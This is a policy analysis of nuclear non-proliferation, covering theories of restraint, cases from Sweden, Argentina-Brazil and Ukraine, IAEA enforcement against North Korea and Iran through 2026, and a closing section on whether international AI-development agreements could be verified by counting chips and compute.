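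Norms are shared beliefs about how a respectable state behaves. A nuclear test brought prestige in the 1960s but condemnation by the 1990s, a change that Sagan credits largely to the NPT. Maria Rost Rublee, who studied Japan and Egypt, argues that the treaty changed how their leaders valued nuclear weapons. The treaty also created commitments that became self-sustaining, as officials acquired budgets and careers that depended on it.

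Rublee's theory would fail where governments had chosen restraint before the norm existed. The political scientist Etel Solingen says they usually did. Potter (2010) reports in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that, in Solingen's study of nine states in East Asia and the Middle East, most decisions to stay non-nuclear came before ratification of the treaty.

Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt use a wider count to argue that norms did influence states. They find that 36 states have had some nuclear weapons activity, and that the share of all states with such activity fell after 1960. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Müller and Schmidt argue that newly independent countries had this standard from the start. But decolonisation added dozens of poor countries to the total, so the share would have fallen even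 without any change in norms.

Solingen's own explanation, restated in *Author's Response*, is that leaders who stay in power by integrating their country into the world economy avoid nuclear weapons because the consequences, including damage to the country's reputation, would hurt growth. Leaders who reject the world economy have less to lose. A government that opened its economy and then sought a bomb would be evidence against her theory. India comes close to being such a case, since it began liberalising in 1991 and tested weapons in 1998, though by then it had been able to explode a nuclear device for 24 years. Her theory may better explain why governments don't start weapons programmes than why they end them.

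In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans argues that the leaders who make a definite decision to build a bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as naturally at odds with an outside enemy and at least the enemy's equal. Their fear and pride make them want the bomb whatever the consequences. Hymans argues that such leaders are rare, and that the treaty seems successful because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". In a separate essay, he adds that sanctions and rewards will not sway the few who do.

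A researcher testing this has to classify leaders by what they said before the nuclear decision, because using the decision itself would make the argument circular. South Korea's Park Chung-hee, who started a weapons programme and gave it up under American pressure, is hard to classify without weakening the theory. If he was an oppositional nationalist, pressure can work on such leaders, and if he wasn't, other leaders can want a bomb too. Hymans could answer that Park never made a final decision to build one, but governments can usually stop before that point, so the theory would then cover few of the cases that matter.

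### Sweden: a weapon against invasion

In 1957 American intelligence expected Sweden to produce its first nuclear weapons in about 1961, according to Potter. The forecast was reasonable. Sweden's defence research institute had studied the bomb since 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons. Sweden also had uranium and was planning heavy-water reactors, which could supply electricity and plutonium.

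Swedish officers wanted the bomb to use against a Soviet invasion, which neutral Sweden expected to face without allies. They planned on about a hundred small weapons to destroy the invading force in its own ports, at sea or on the beaches. Their plan fits the security theory well, but the end of the programme fits it less well, because the Soviet Union was no weaker in the mid-1960s than it had been ten years earlier.

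Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, and their women's organisation led the opposition from 1956. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards acquiring it but chose to postpone the decision. From 1958 the government officially allowed only research on protection against nuclear attack, though its scientists interpreted this limit broadly and kept the option of a bomb open.

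During the delay the bomb became less attractive. It would have taken money from fighter aircraft and other conventional forces, which began to worry officers who had supported it. Many also assumed that the United States would help Sweden in a war, even without a formal alliance. Sweden had meanwhile become a leading advocate of disarmament, a role that a Swedish bomb would have ruined. By the mid-1960s the military leadership had stopped asking for one, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

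Montgomery includes Sweden among the countries that never went beyond exploring a weapon because their motivation was weak, but notes that its programme was much more advanced than Japan's. Swedish officers strongly wanted the bomb in the 1950s, so weak motivation does not describe that decade. The political decision against the bomb came before the treaty took effect, so international inspectors cannot have caused it. But Erlander had tied Sweden's choice to West Germany's, so Swedish restraint depended partly on what others did.

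### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil expanded their nuclear programmes under military governments in the 1970s. They refused to join the NPT, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and neither fully accepted the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Each also secretly developed uranium enrichment, Argentina by gaseous diffusion and Brazil with centrifuges run by its navy.

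How much Argentina or Brazil wanted a bomb is uncertain. Montgomery classes both as cases of limited pursuit without a clear reason to go further. Hymans, whose case studies include Argentina, does not count its generals as leaders who had decided on a weapon. Some Brazilian officers went further. They had apparently dug a deep shaft for a nuclear test at an air force site, and President Fernando Collor publicly closed the shaft in 1990.

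The two countries opened up gradually:

- In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.
- In 1983 Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant shortly before announcing it publicly, and Brazil returned the courtesy in 1987.
- In 1985 the new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, set up a joint group on nuclear policy. Over the next few years they visited each other's most sensitive plants.
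- In 1990 their successors renounced nuclear explosives, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

ABACC keeps a common set of nuclear material accounts and sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Under a four-party agreement signed in December 1991, the IAEA also applies safeguards in both countries and draws its own conclusions. This arrangement let the two governments accept inspection of all their nuclear material without joining the NPT. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

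Supporters of the security theory point out that Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1828. That was also true in the 1970s, before they changed their nuclear policies, so it cannot explain the change. Sagan adds that losing the 1982 Falklands War to nuclear-armed Britain should have made Argentina more interested in a bomb. He prefers Solingen's explanation, that banks, exporters and other groups that needed foreign markets had gained influence.

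The timing fits her theory only partly. Argentina and Brazil began easing their nuclear rivalry under military rule and went further under Alfonsín and Sarney, who were not consistent economic liberalisers. Brazil stopped paying interest on much of its foreign debt in February 1987, five months before Sarney toured the Argentine enrichment plant. The presidents who agreed to mutual inspection, Carlos Menem and Collor, fit the theory much better. Foreign trade probably helps explain why the two countries accepted binding inspections, but not why their suspicion had eased years earlier.

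### Ukraine and the inherited arsenal

Ukraine had more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Its parliament voted in November 1994 to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996.

Prominent realists, who expect states to arm against threats, thought it irrational for Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed them to deter Russia. In polls cited by Sagan, public support in Ukraine for keeping the weapons rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993.

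Mariana Budjeryn, who used Ukrainian archives, memoirs and interviews, finds that the NPT framed Ukraine's whole debate about nuclear weapons. The treaty offered only two respectable positions, nuclear-weapon state and non-nuclear-weapon state, and Ukraine could not join as the first. According to Potter (2022), in *Article Review 1142*, Budjeryn concludes that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all wanted to enter the world as good citizens, not pariahs. In July 1990, while still part of the Soviet Union and before Washington offered money for the warheads, Ukraine declared that it would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons.

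The declaration was also a response to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and a way to separate the country from Moscow. Distrust of Russia later weakened the commitment, as the polls show.

Accounts that stress money cite the reactor fuel and financial help that Russia and the United States promised Ukraine in January 1994 in return for the warheads. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and American officials had made clear that its access to foreign capital depended on disarmament. Potter concluded from his research in the 1990s that the treaty was only a secondary influence. But in his 2022 review, he calls Budjeryn's finding that the treaty played a critical role perhaps her most important.

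The two explanations are compatible, since the norm probably shaped the bargain and the money and pressure led Ukraine to accept it. Sagan argues that a nuclear Ukraine would have been grouped with France and China if the NPT had not existed, but that under the treaty it would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. Western governments could therefore more credibly threaten to isolate it jointly. The treaty also let Ukrainian leaders present American money as help in keeping an international promise, when it might otherwise have looked like a foreign government buying their weapons.

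Another objection is that Ukraine had little to give up. Hymans notes that Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons, because Moscow kept the means to launch them. Ukraine could build missiles but had no industry for maintaining warheads. Still, the warheads contained plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make. Keeping the arsenal would have been dangerous, but Ukrainian engineers might have been able to reuse that material after several years if Russia and the United States had let them.

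In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders but did not promise to defend them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Many commentators concluded that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons and that other governments would learn from its mistake. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then explained that it was not seeking the weapons.

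Potter doubts that the war will change the calculation in most countries, though he warns that the norm is weaker than it was in the 1990s. People who draw the popular lesson from the invasion also assume a Ukraine that already had a working deterrent. To get one, Ukraine would have had to survive years of isolation and perhaps a Russian attack on the sites where it was working on the warheads. But a government choosing today whether to give up weapons it fully controls could reasonably trust written assurances less than Ukraine did.

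### When restraint depends on the neighbours

If governments forgo the bomb partly because others do, as Kaplow argues, then low demand is hard to separate from the treaty's effect. Sagan reaches a similar conclusion by considering states' security motives, since a state that would like to be the only nuclear power in its region can expect its rivals to build the bomb too.

Let *q* be the chance a government gives to its neighbour secretly building a bomb. If the neighbour isn't, building one is a waste that costs *k*. If the neighbour is, staying unarmed does extra harm *h*. The government will hold back as long as:

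**q × h < (1 − q) × k**

If *k* is 2 and *h* is 8, a country holds back when *q* is below 20 per cent. Suppose inspections lower its estimate of *q* from 30 to 10 per cent. It then drops the idea of a bomb, and a historian who later reads its files finds a government with little interest in nuclear weapons. For a country without serious enemies, *h* might be only 0.5. It would hold back at any estimate below 80 per cent, so inspections would make almost no difference.

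Hymans doubts that many governments were in the first position. By the mid-1970s, when the treaty began to matter, there were already far more states able to build a bomb than states that had one. He adds that the weak inspections at the time could hardly have reassured a government inclined to distrust its neighbours. If such governments had been tempted to build a bomb, he argues, they would have cheated.

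His point about timing is strong evidence that much restraint had other causes. His point about weak inspections is less convincing, because governments can be reassured by inspections that are weaker than they realise. Few outsiders knew before 1991 how much Iraq had hidden. Governments also judged their neighbours by intelligence, by what those neighbours bought, and by years of visible behaviour. Potter cautions that Hymans and Solingen base their case against the treaty on only 13 states.

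Potter also describes a forecasting project that studied 13 countries and found little sign that one state's bomb would quickly lead others to build their own. The researchers expected hardly any proliferation in the following decade, and none of the 13 acquired a weapon. If countries do react so weakly to one another, most governments need little reassurance. But no neighbour of these countries acquired its first bomb during that decade either, so the forecast was not tested in the situation most likely to prove it wrong.

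The three cases only partly show whether states lost interest in the bomb independently of the treaty. In Sweden and in Argentina and Brazil, interest faded before the NPT applied, so the treaty was not necessary. But some assurance about other states probably was necessary, since Sweden was watching West Germany and the two South American governments went to great trouble to reassure each other. The treaty did matter in Ukraine, but not by reassuring it about Russia, which kept its thousands of nuclear weapons.

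### Would inspections still be needed?

Verification is much easier when few states want the bomb. Governments with no weapons plans give up little by opening their plants to inspectors, who can then concentrate on a few doubtful countries. If fifty governments had been secretly determined to build bombs, they probably would not have accepted the IAEA's system, and its small inspection force probably could not have run it.

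Even if most states don't want the bomb, verification is still necessary, because outsiders cannot see demand directly. Argentina and Brazil had largely lost interest in nuclear weapons by 1991, but still wanted inspectors in each other's plants. Without that access, each would have had to infer the other's intentions from an enrichment programme that the other's armed forces had begun in secret.

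A country's intentions can also change faster than its equipment. If Hymans is right that the decision to seek the bomb depends on a rare kind of leader, an election or a coup could bring one to power in a country that has enriched uranium peacefully for decades. That leader would already have an enrichment plant, and neighbouring countries would need to know quickly if its use changed.

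## What happens after a violation is found?

Inspectors can catch a government cheating without being able to stop it. The IAEA's Board reports the violation to the Security Council, whose permanent members may disagree about punishing it. Sanctions or bombing may fail even when governments agree to use them. North Korea and Iran have been the longest tests of enforcement.

### North Korea from the first discrepancy to the first test

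North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated once, in 1990. Inspectors took wipe samples at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when plutonium was last purified. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the reprocessing waste, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

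Nobody could tell whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium. American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold reprocessing waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and China abstained even on that request.

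North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor and refused to let inspectors set aside the ones that would have revealed the reactor's history. The rods held roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium, or three significant quantities. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang instead, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

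Under this deal North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised to arrange two power reactors for it, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was ready. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. But North Korea did not have to answer their questions about its earlier plutonium until the first power reactor was well advanced.

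Critics said the deal rewarded a violator and left the original discrepancy unexplained. Its defenders point out that North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made enough plutonium for about thirty bombs a year. Both arguments are fair, but the freeze also did nothing about the centrifuge technology that North Korea was buying from the Khan network.

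In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment, and Washington soon stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. It then reprocessed the 8,000 rods that inspectors had monitored for eight years.

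The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council a second time in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions on its nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. Inspectors had noticed the discrepancy within months of arriving, which gave governments fourteen years to act on it before the test.

### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

North Korea may be a misleading guide to whether sanctions work. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller argues that they work mainly as a threat. A leader who expects to lose American trade or aid may never start a weapons programme, and that success goes unrecorded. The leaders who go ahead are mostly those with little American trade or aid to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed fall on the countries most likely to resist them.

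Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions all of them, and one gives up. A historian who looked only at the sanctions imposed would find a success rate of 20 per cent, even though the threat and the sanctions together stopped sixteen of the twenty governments, or 80 per cent.

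In their review of Miller's book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) say he sets two conditions. The threat has to be credible, either because Congress has passed a law requiring sanctions or because Washington has imposed them. The state also has to depend heavily on the United States for trade, aid or troops. North Korea lacked the forms of dependence that mattered most, since it had almost no American trade to lose and no American protection.

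The reviewers broadly accept the finding. Matthew Fuhrmann reads the book as implying that far more than nine countries would have nuclear weapons today without American policy. Julia Macdonald is more cautious about the cause, because exporters tightened their controls in the same years that Congress passed its sanctions laws, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Andrew Coe disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. Sanctions make building a bomb less attractive and rewards make restraint more attractive, so in theory either should work if it is large enough and credible. Negotiators may also turn to rewards after threats have failed, which would make rewards look weak for the same reason that sanctions do.

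If Miller is right, failing to punish a violator could do harm beyond that case, because other governments would learn that the threat was empty. But the threat he describes would do little against a country that has already cut itself off from the United States.

### Osirak and the record of bombing

Bombing is the other way to enforce the rules, although the NPT does not authorise it. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq was an NPT member and the reactor was under safeguards, but Israel said Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The next year the IAEA's General Conference voted not to recognise the Israeli delegation, and the United States walked out in response.

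Supporters of the raid note that Iraq never replaced the reactor and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the raid achieved much, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to make plutonium at Osirak. He cites figures showing that Iraq's nuclear effort grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

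Braut-Hegghammer goes further, arguing that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start the covert programme. Her Iraqi sources date the programme from the raid. On her account, Israel gained some time in the early 1980s because the covert route was slower, but it faced a more determined opponent afterwards.

The disagreement is partly about what Iraq would have done without the raid. If Saddam would have taken plutonium from a working Osirak, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, but if the project would have continued without a clear purpose, the raid helped create the danger it was meant to remove. The Iraqi sources support Braut-Hegghammer's account of what the government had decided by 1981, but they cannot show what Saddam would have ordered later, with the reactor running and his army losing ground to Iran.

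Comparing many attacks does not settle the matter either. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when the two countries' foreign policies diverged and when the target was highly autocratic. Hostile dictatorships might have kept pursuing a bomb anyway, so counting the programmes that survived bombing could make attacks look less effective than they are.

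Israel's 2007 raid on Syria seems to have worked better than its raid on Iraq, since no evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt its reactor. Syria had relied on North Korean help, according to American officials, and the raid destroyed the centre of its project. Iraq, by contrast, had its own scientists and could change methods. By 2025 Iran had scientists, thousands of centrifuges and a large stock of enriched uranium.

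### Iran's exposure and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to produce heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and pieced together a history of undeclared work going back to the 1980s. Britain, France and Germany offered talks, and Iran suspended enrichment while the talks lasted. After Iran restarted uranium conversion in 2005, the Board found it in non-compliance and, in February 2006, reported it to the Security Council.

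The Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges, from 164 in its first working cascade at Natanz in 2006 to about 19,000 installed in 2013. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders disclosed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had mentioned to the IAEA only days earlier.

Much harsher American and European sanctions on oil and banking followed in 2012. In July 2015 Iran accepted the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five recognised nuclear powers and Germany. It agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and run 5,060 old-model centrifuges. It also applied the Additional Protocol. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

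The limit on centrifuges gave outsiders time to react. At about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) per centrifuge per year, 5,060 centrifuges could produce roughly 4,600 SWU a year, slightly less than the 5,000 that Kemp says one weapon requires. American officials accordingly said that Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for its first bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

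The negotiators also found a way around the veto, a procedure that became known as snapback. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the old UN resolutions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto keeping them lifted, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran alone.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, objecting that the limits expired too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its armed allies abroad. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level for which it had no convincing civilian need.

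Supporters of the agreement blame its collapse on the United States, which withdrew while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Opponents answer that Iran could expand its program so quickly only because the agreement had let it keep its centrifuges. Both can be true, but the inspectors are hardly to blame, since they reported each new step as Iran took it.

### The Board's finding and the strikes of June 2025

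The IAEA's oldest dispute with Iran concerned uranium traces at places that Iran had never declared. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and inspectors later found uranium particles at some of the places identified from the archive. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

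Israel started bombing the next day, saying that Iran was close to a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress that March that they did not think Iran was building one. On 22 June the United States joined in and bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* (2025) identified at least one hole above the buried enrichment hall at Natanz and judged the site probably destroyed. The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years.

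As far as anyone can show, the attacks damaged the plants much more than the uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons by the agency's own measure if Iran enriched it further. By the formula for separative work given earlier, a plant that left its waste at 20 per cent would need about 49 kilograms of this material and only 62 SWU to make one significant quantity at 90 per cent. That is little more than 1 per cent of the 5,000 SWU needed if the plant starts with natural uranium. If each centrifuge does 5 SWU a year, a workshop with 174 of them could finish in under four weeks, though Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium into a weapon.

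A hidden workshop of that size is the main worry. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it had built but never installed. In November 2025 the IAEA still judged that the enriched uranium had not left the sites where Iran had stored it, but the agency was relying on satellite images.

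The agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June 2025 because of the danger. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, and Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives Iran's reasons as safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Inspectors returned to undamaged sites that autumn. By February 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after war*, Iran had allowed at least one visit to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station, but none to the bombed facilities.

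### Were nuclear sites hit again in 2026?

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all its inspections in the country.

News reports differ on whether this war reached nuclear sites. Many describe the places that inspectors cannot enter as those bombed in June 2025, which can suggest that nothing happened to nuclear sites afterwards. The agency's account also changed. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said on 2 March that he had no indication of a hit. The next day, TRT World (2026) reported that the agency had used new satellite images to confirm damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. On 4 March the agency also reported damage to two buildings near the Isfahan site, but none to any facility containing nuclear material, according to Dawn's *No damage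 to facilities containing nuclear material in Iran* (2026).

More serious strikes came later that month. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* reports that a strike on 18 March destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. On 27 March Israel disabled the heavy water plant near Arak and struck a uranium ore processing plant at Ardakan. Israel said Iran had been rebuilding the heavy water plant and called it a key site for making weapons plutonium (Kurdistan24's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Iranian Heavy Water Plant Damaged After Israeli Strike*). The IAEA said the plant held no declared nuclear material, and Iran had never finished the reactor next to it.

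Nuclear sites were hit again in 2026. The agency's own verification report lists the heavy water plant and Ardakan as attacked that year, and a footnote adds a new strike at Karaj, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). Iran also says that American strikes in July hit the power station it is building at Darkhovin. There is no public confirmation that the bombs reached the enriched uranium.

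### The referral and the November Board

The Board took fifteen months to send its June 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council. On 9 September 2026 it adopted a resolution making the referral, its first of Iran in twenty years, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained.

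Russia and China can also veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). Britain, France and Germany had already used snapback, which Russia and China could not veto, to restore the six old resolutions in September 2025. But Russia and China say that those resolutions are no longer valid, and snapback could not make the two countries enforce them.

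When the Board met again in November 2026, inspectors had not been to the bombed sites for seventeen months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they had inspected only the Bushehr power station since the summer. The agency's own statements record the visits of autumn 2025, an inspection of Bushehr in early June 2026 and the September visit there, although some accounts, including JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, say the September visit was the only one to Iran since June 2025.

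In its report for the meeting, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran has still not let it inspect (Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is. It also can't rule out that Iran has diverted its declared uranium, although it believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent material remains at one site.

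Grossi has proposed a gradual return in small technical steps, but conditions for one were poor. In the week of the meeting, American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on Qeshm Island, and Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

### Iran's case and the Western reply

Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), gives the country's fullest defence in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He says that no country could open its plants to inspectors during a war, and that the IAEA admitted the danger by withdrawing its own staff. He cites two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on obligations that have become impossible to perform and the other on fundamental changes of circumstances. He adds that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even "one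 gram" of material in Iran. The head of Iran's atomic agency wants an agreed procedure for inspecting bombed sites before anyone enters them.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accept that safety concerns have affected inspections but say that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out. They say that the IAEA's Statute required the referral, and that the Board delayed it for more than a year to give Iran another chance.

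Iran has good grounds to object to the attacks. The IAEA's General Conference has declared that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, and one of the four governments demanding access to the sites had bombed them. American forces were still striking targets in Iran that November, so Iran's concern for safety is hard to dismiss.

Iran's legal argument does not fully justify its position. The article on impossibility applies when something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and it does not cover danger to inspectors. Iran could also report on its uranium without admitting anyone. In 2025 the agency asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged plants, and has received neither. Iran may fear that a report would give its enemies a list of targets. That fear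 is understandable, but without a report other countries cannot tell whether Iran is protecting its uranium or preparing to use it.

The claim about diversion also does not address the Board's June 2025 finding, which was about unexplained uranium at undeclared places. The Board can act without proof of diversion.

### Warning without enforcement

The table shows how the Security Council responded when the Board reported a member of the treaty.

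| Country | First evidence or finding | Report to the Council | The Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992 | 1993 and 2003 | Nuclear sanctions only after the 2006 test |
| Iran | 2002 | 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Libya | 2003 | 2004, for information | Welcomed its decision to disarm |
| Syria | 2008 | 2011 | No action |
| Iran | June 2025 | September 2026 | Russia and China can block new sanctions |

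On one reading, the inspectors did their job and the political response failed. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992, and they could state Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to a tenth of a kilogram on the day the bombing began. In both cases governments had years of warning but disagreed about what to do, and in 2018 the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, which inspectors said was working. Better seals and more cameras would not have changed those decisions.

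A government might also conclude from this record that admitting inspectors exposes its plants without protecting them. Inspection is supposed to reassure other countries so that they have no need to attack, but Israel bombed safeguarded facilities in 1981 and again in 2025. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked in this way, while Iran stayed in and was bombed. If enough governments drew that conclusion, they would give inspectors less information, and inspections would no longer provide early warning.

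Iran is a poor model for most members, because it hid facilities for years and was enriching far beyond its civilian needs. Japan has a much larger nuclear industry, and no country threatens to bomb it over that. Other members have not started to restrict inspections since June 2025, which favours the first reading so far. The second reading is stronger for states with powerful enemies and something to hide, which are the states inspectors most need to enter.

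The strikes also reduced what outsiders know. Until 13 June 2025, if Iran had moved its 60 per cent uranium to another plant, inspectors could have reported it within weeks. The bombing delayed Iran's known route to a weapon, perhaps by a year or two, but ended the regular checks that would have shown whether Iran was trying another route.

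## Could AI development be inspected as nuclear material is?

IAEA inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because it can be weighed, stays where someone puts it and cannot be copied. An agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would also need something for inspectors to count.

### What would an inspector count?

To build a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. The chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, and the finished weights are the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Algorithms are the methods for designing and training the model, and better ones reach the same result with less compute.

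| | Fissile material | AI chips | Training compute | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | Yes, costly to make | Yes, few makers | Yes, limited by chips and time | Not after training | Not after publication |
| Visible? | Emits radiation, and its production leaves particles | Large clusters are, loose chips are not | Only through chips, power use and records | No | No |
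| Measurable? | By weight and isotopes | By counting | By estimate | Size is, danger needs testing | Hardly |
| Easy to copy? | Impossible | Very hard | Impossible, though its product is easy to copy | Yes | Yes |
| Do civil and dangerous uses look different? | Partly, by enrichment level | No | Hardly | Not without tests | Hardly |

Chips are the closest AI equivalent of fissile material. Baker notes that fewer companies and countries control the supply of advanced chips than control uranium and the equipment to process it. But chips leave no traces like the uranium particles that inspectors collect on cotton cloths. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because finding a secret data centre appears difficult.

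Weights are much harder to control. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, the material balance should show a loss, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A researcher can memorize a new algorithm and leave with no physical copy.

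Most proposals therefore start with chips and the computing they do. A monitor could work out how much computing a site's chips were capable of and ask the operator to explain all of it:

**compute unaccounted for = chip capacity − declared work − idle capacity**

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes one version that uses power meters to estimate the total computation. Any such estimate would have a margin of error. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, and monitors can establish the total only to within 5 per cent. Over 100 days, that margin amounts to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a large training run. Large reprocessing plants have the same weakness, because they handle so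 much nuclear material that a small percentage error can hide a significant amount.

Even with a perfect count, inspectors would not know what the computing was for. Power reactors have no use for uranium enriched to 90 per cent, so a single sample of it can alert inspectors. But a company training an office assistant and an army training a system to attack computer networks may use the same chips in the same way, and one model may do both jobs. Inspectors would have to identify the model, data and code, then test them for whatever the agreement prohibits. Baker and colleagues treat designing rules and tests that capture the danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

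### Why some technologies escape arms control

Almost every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit some of these technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by two properties. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use. Outsiders can easily tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel looks like one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors need to see much more of it.

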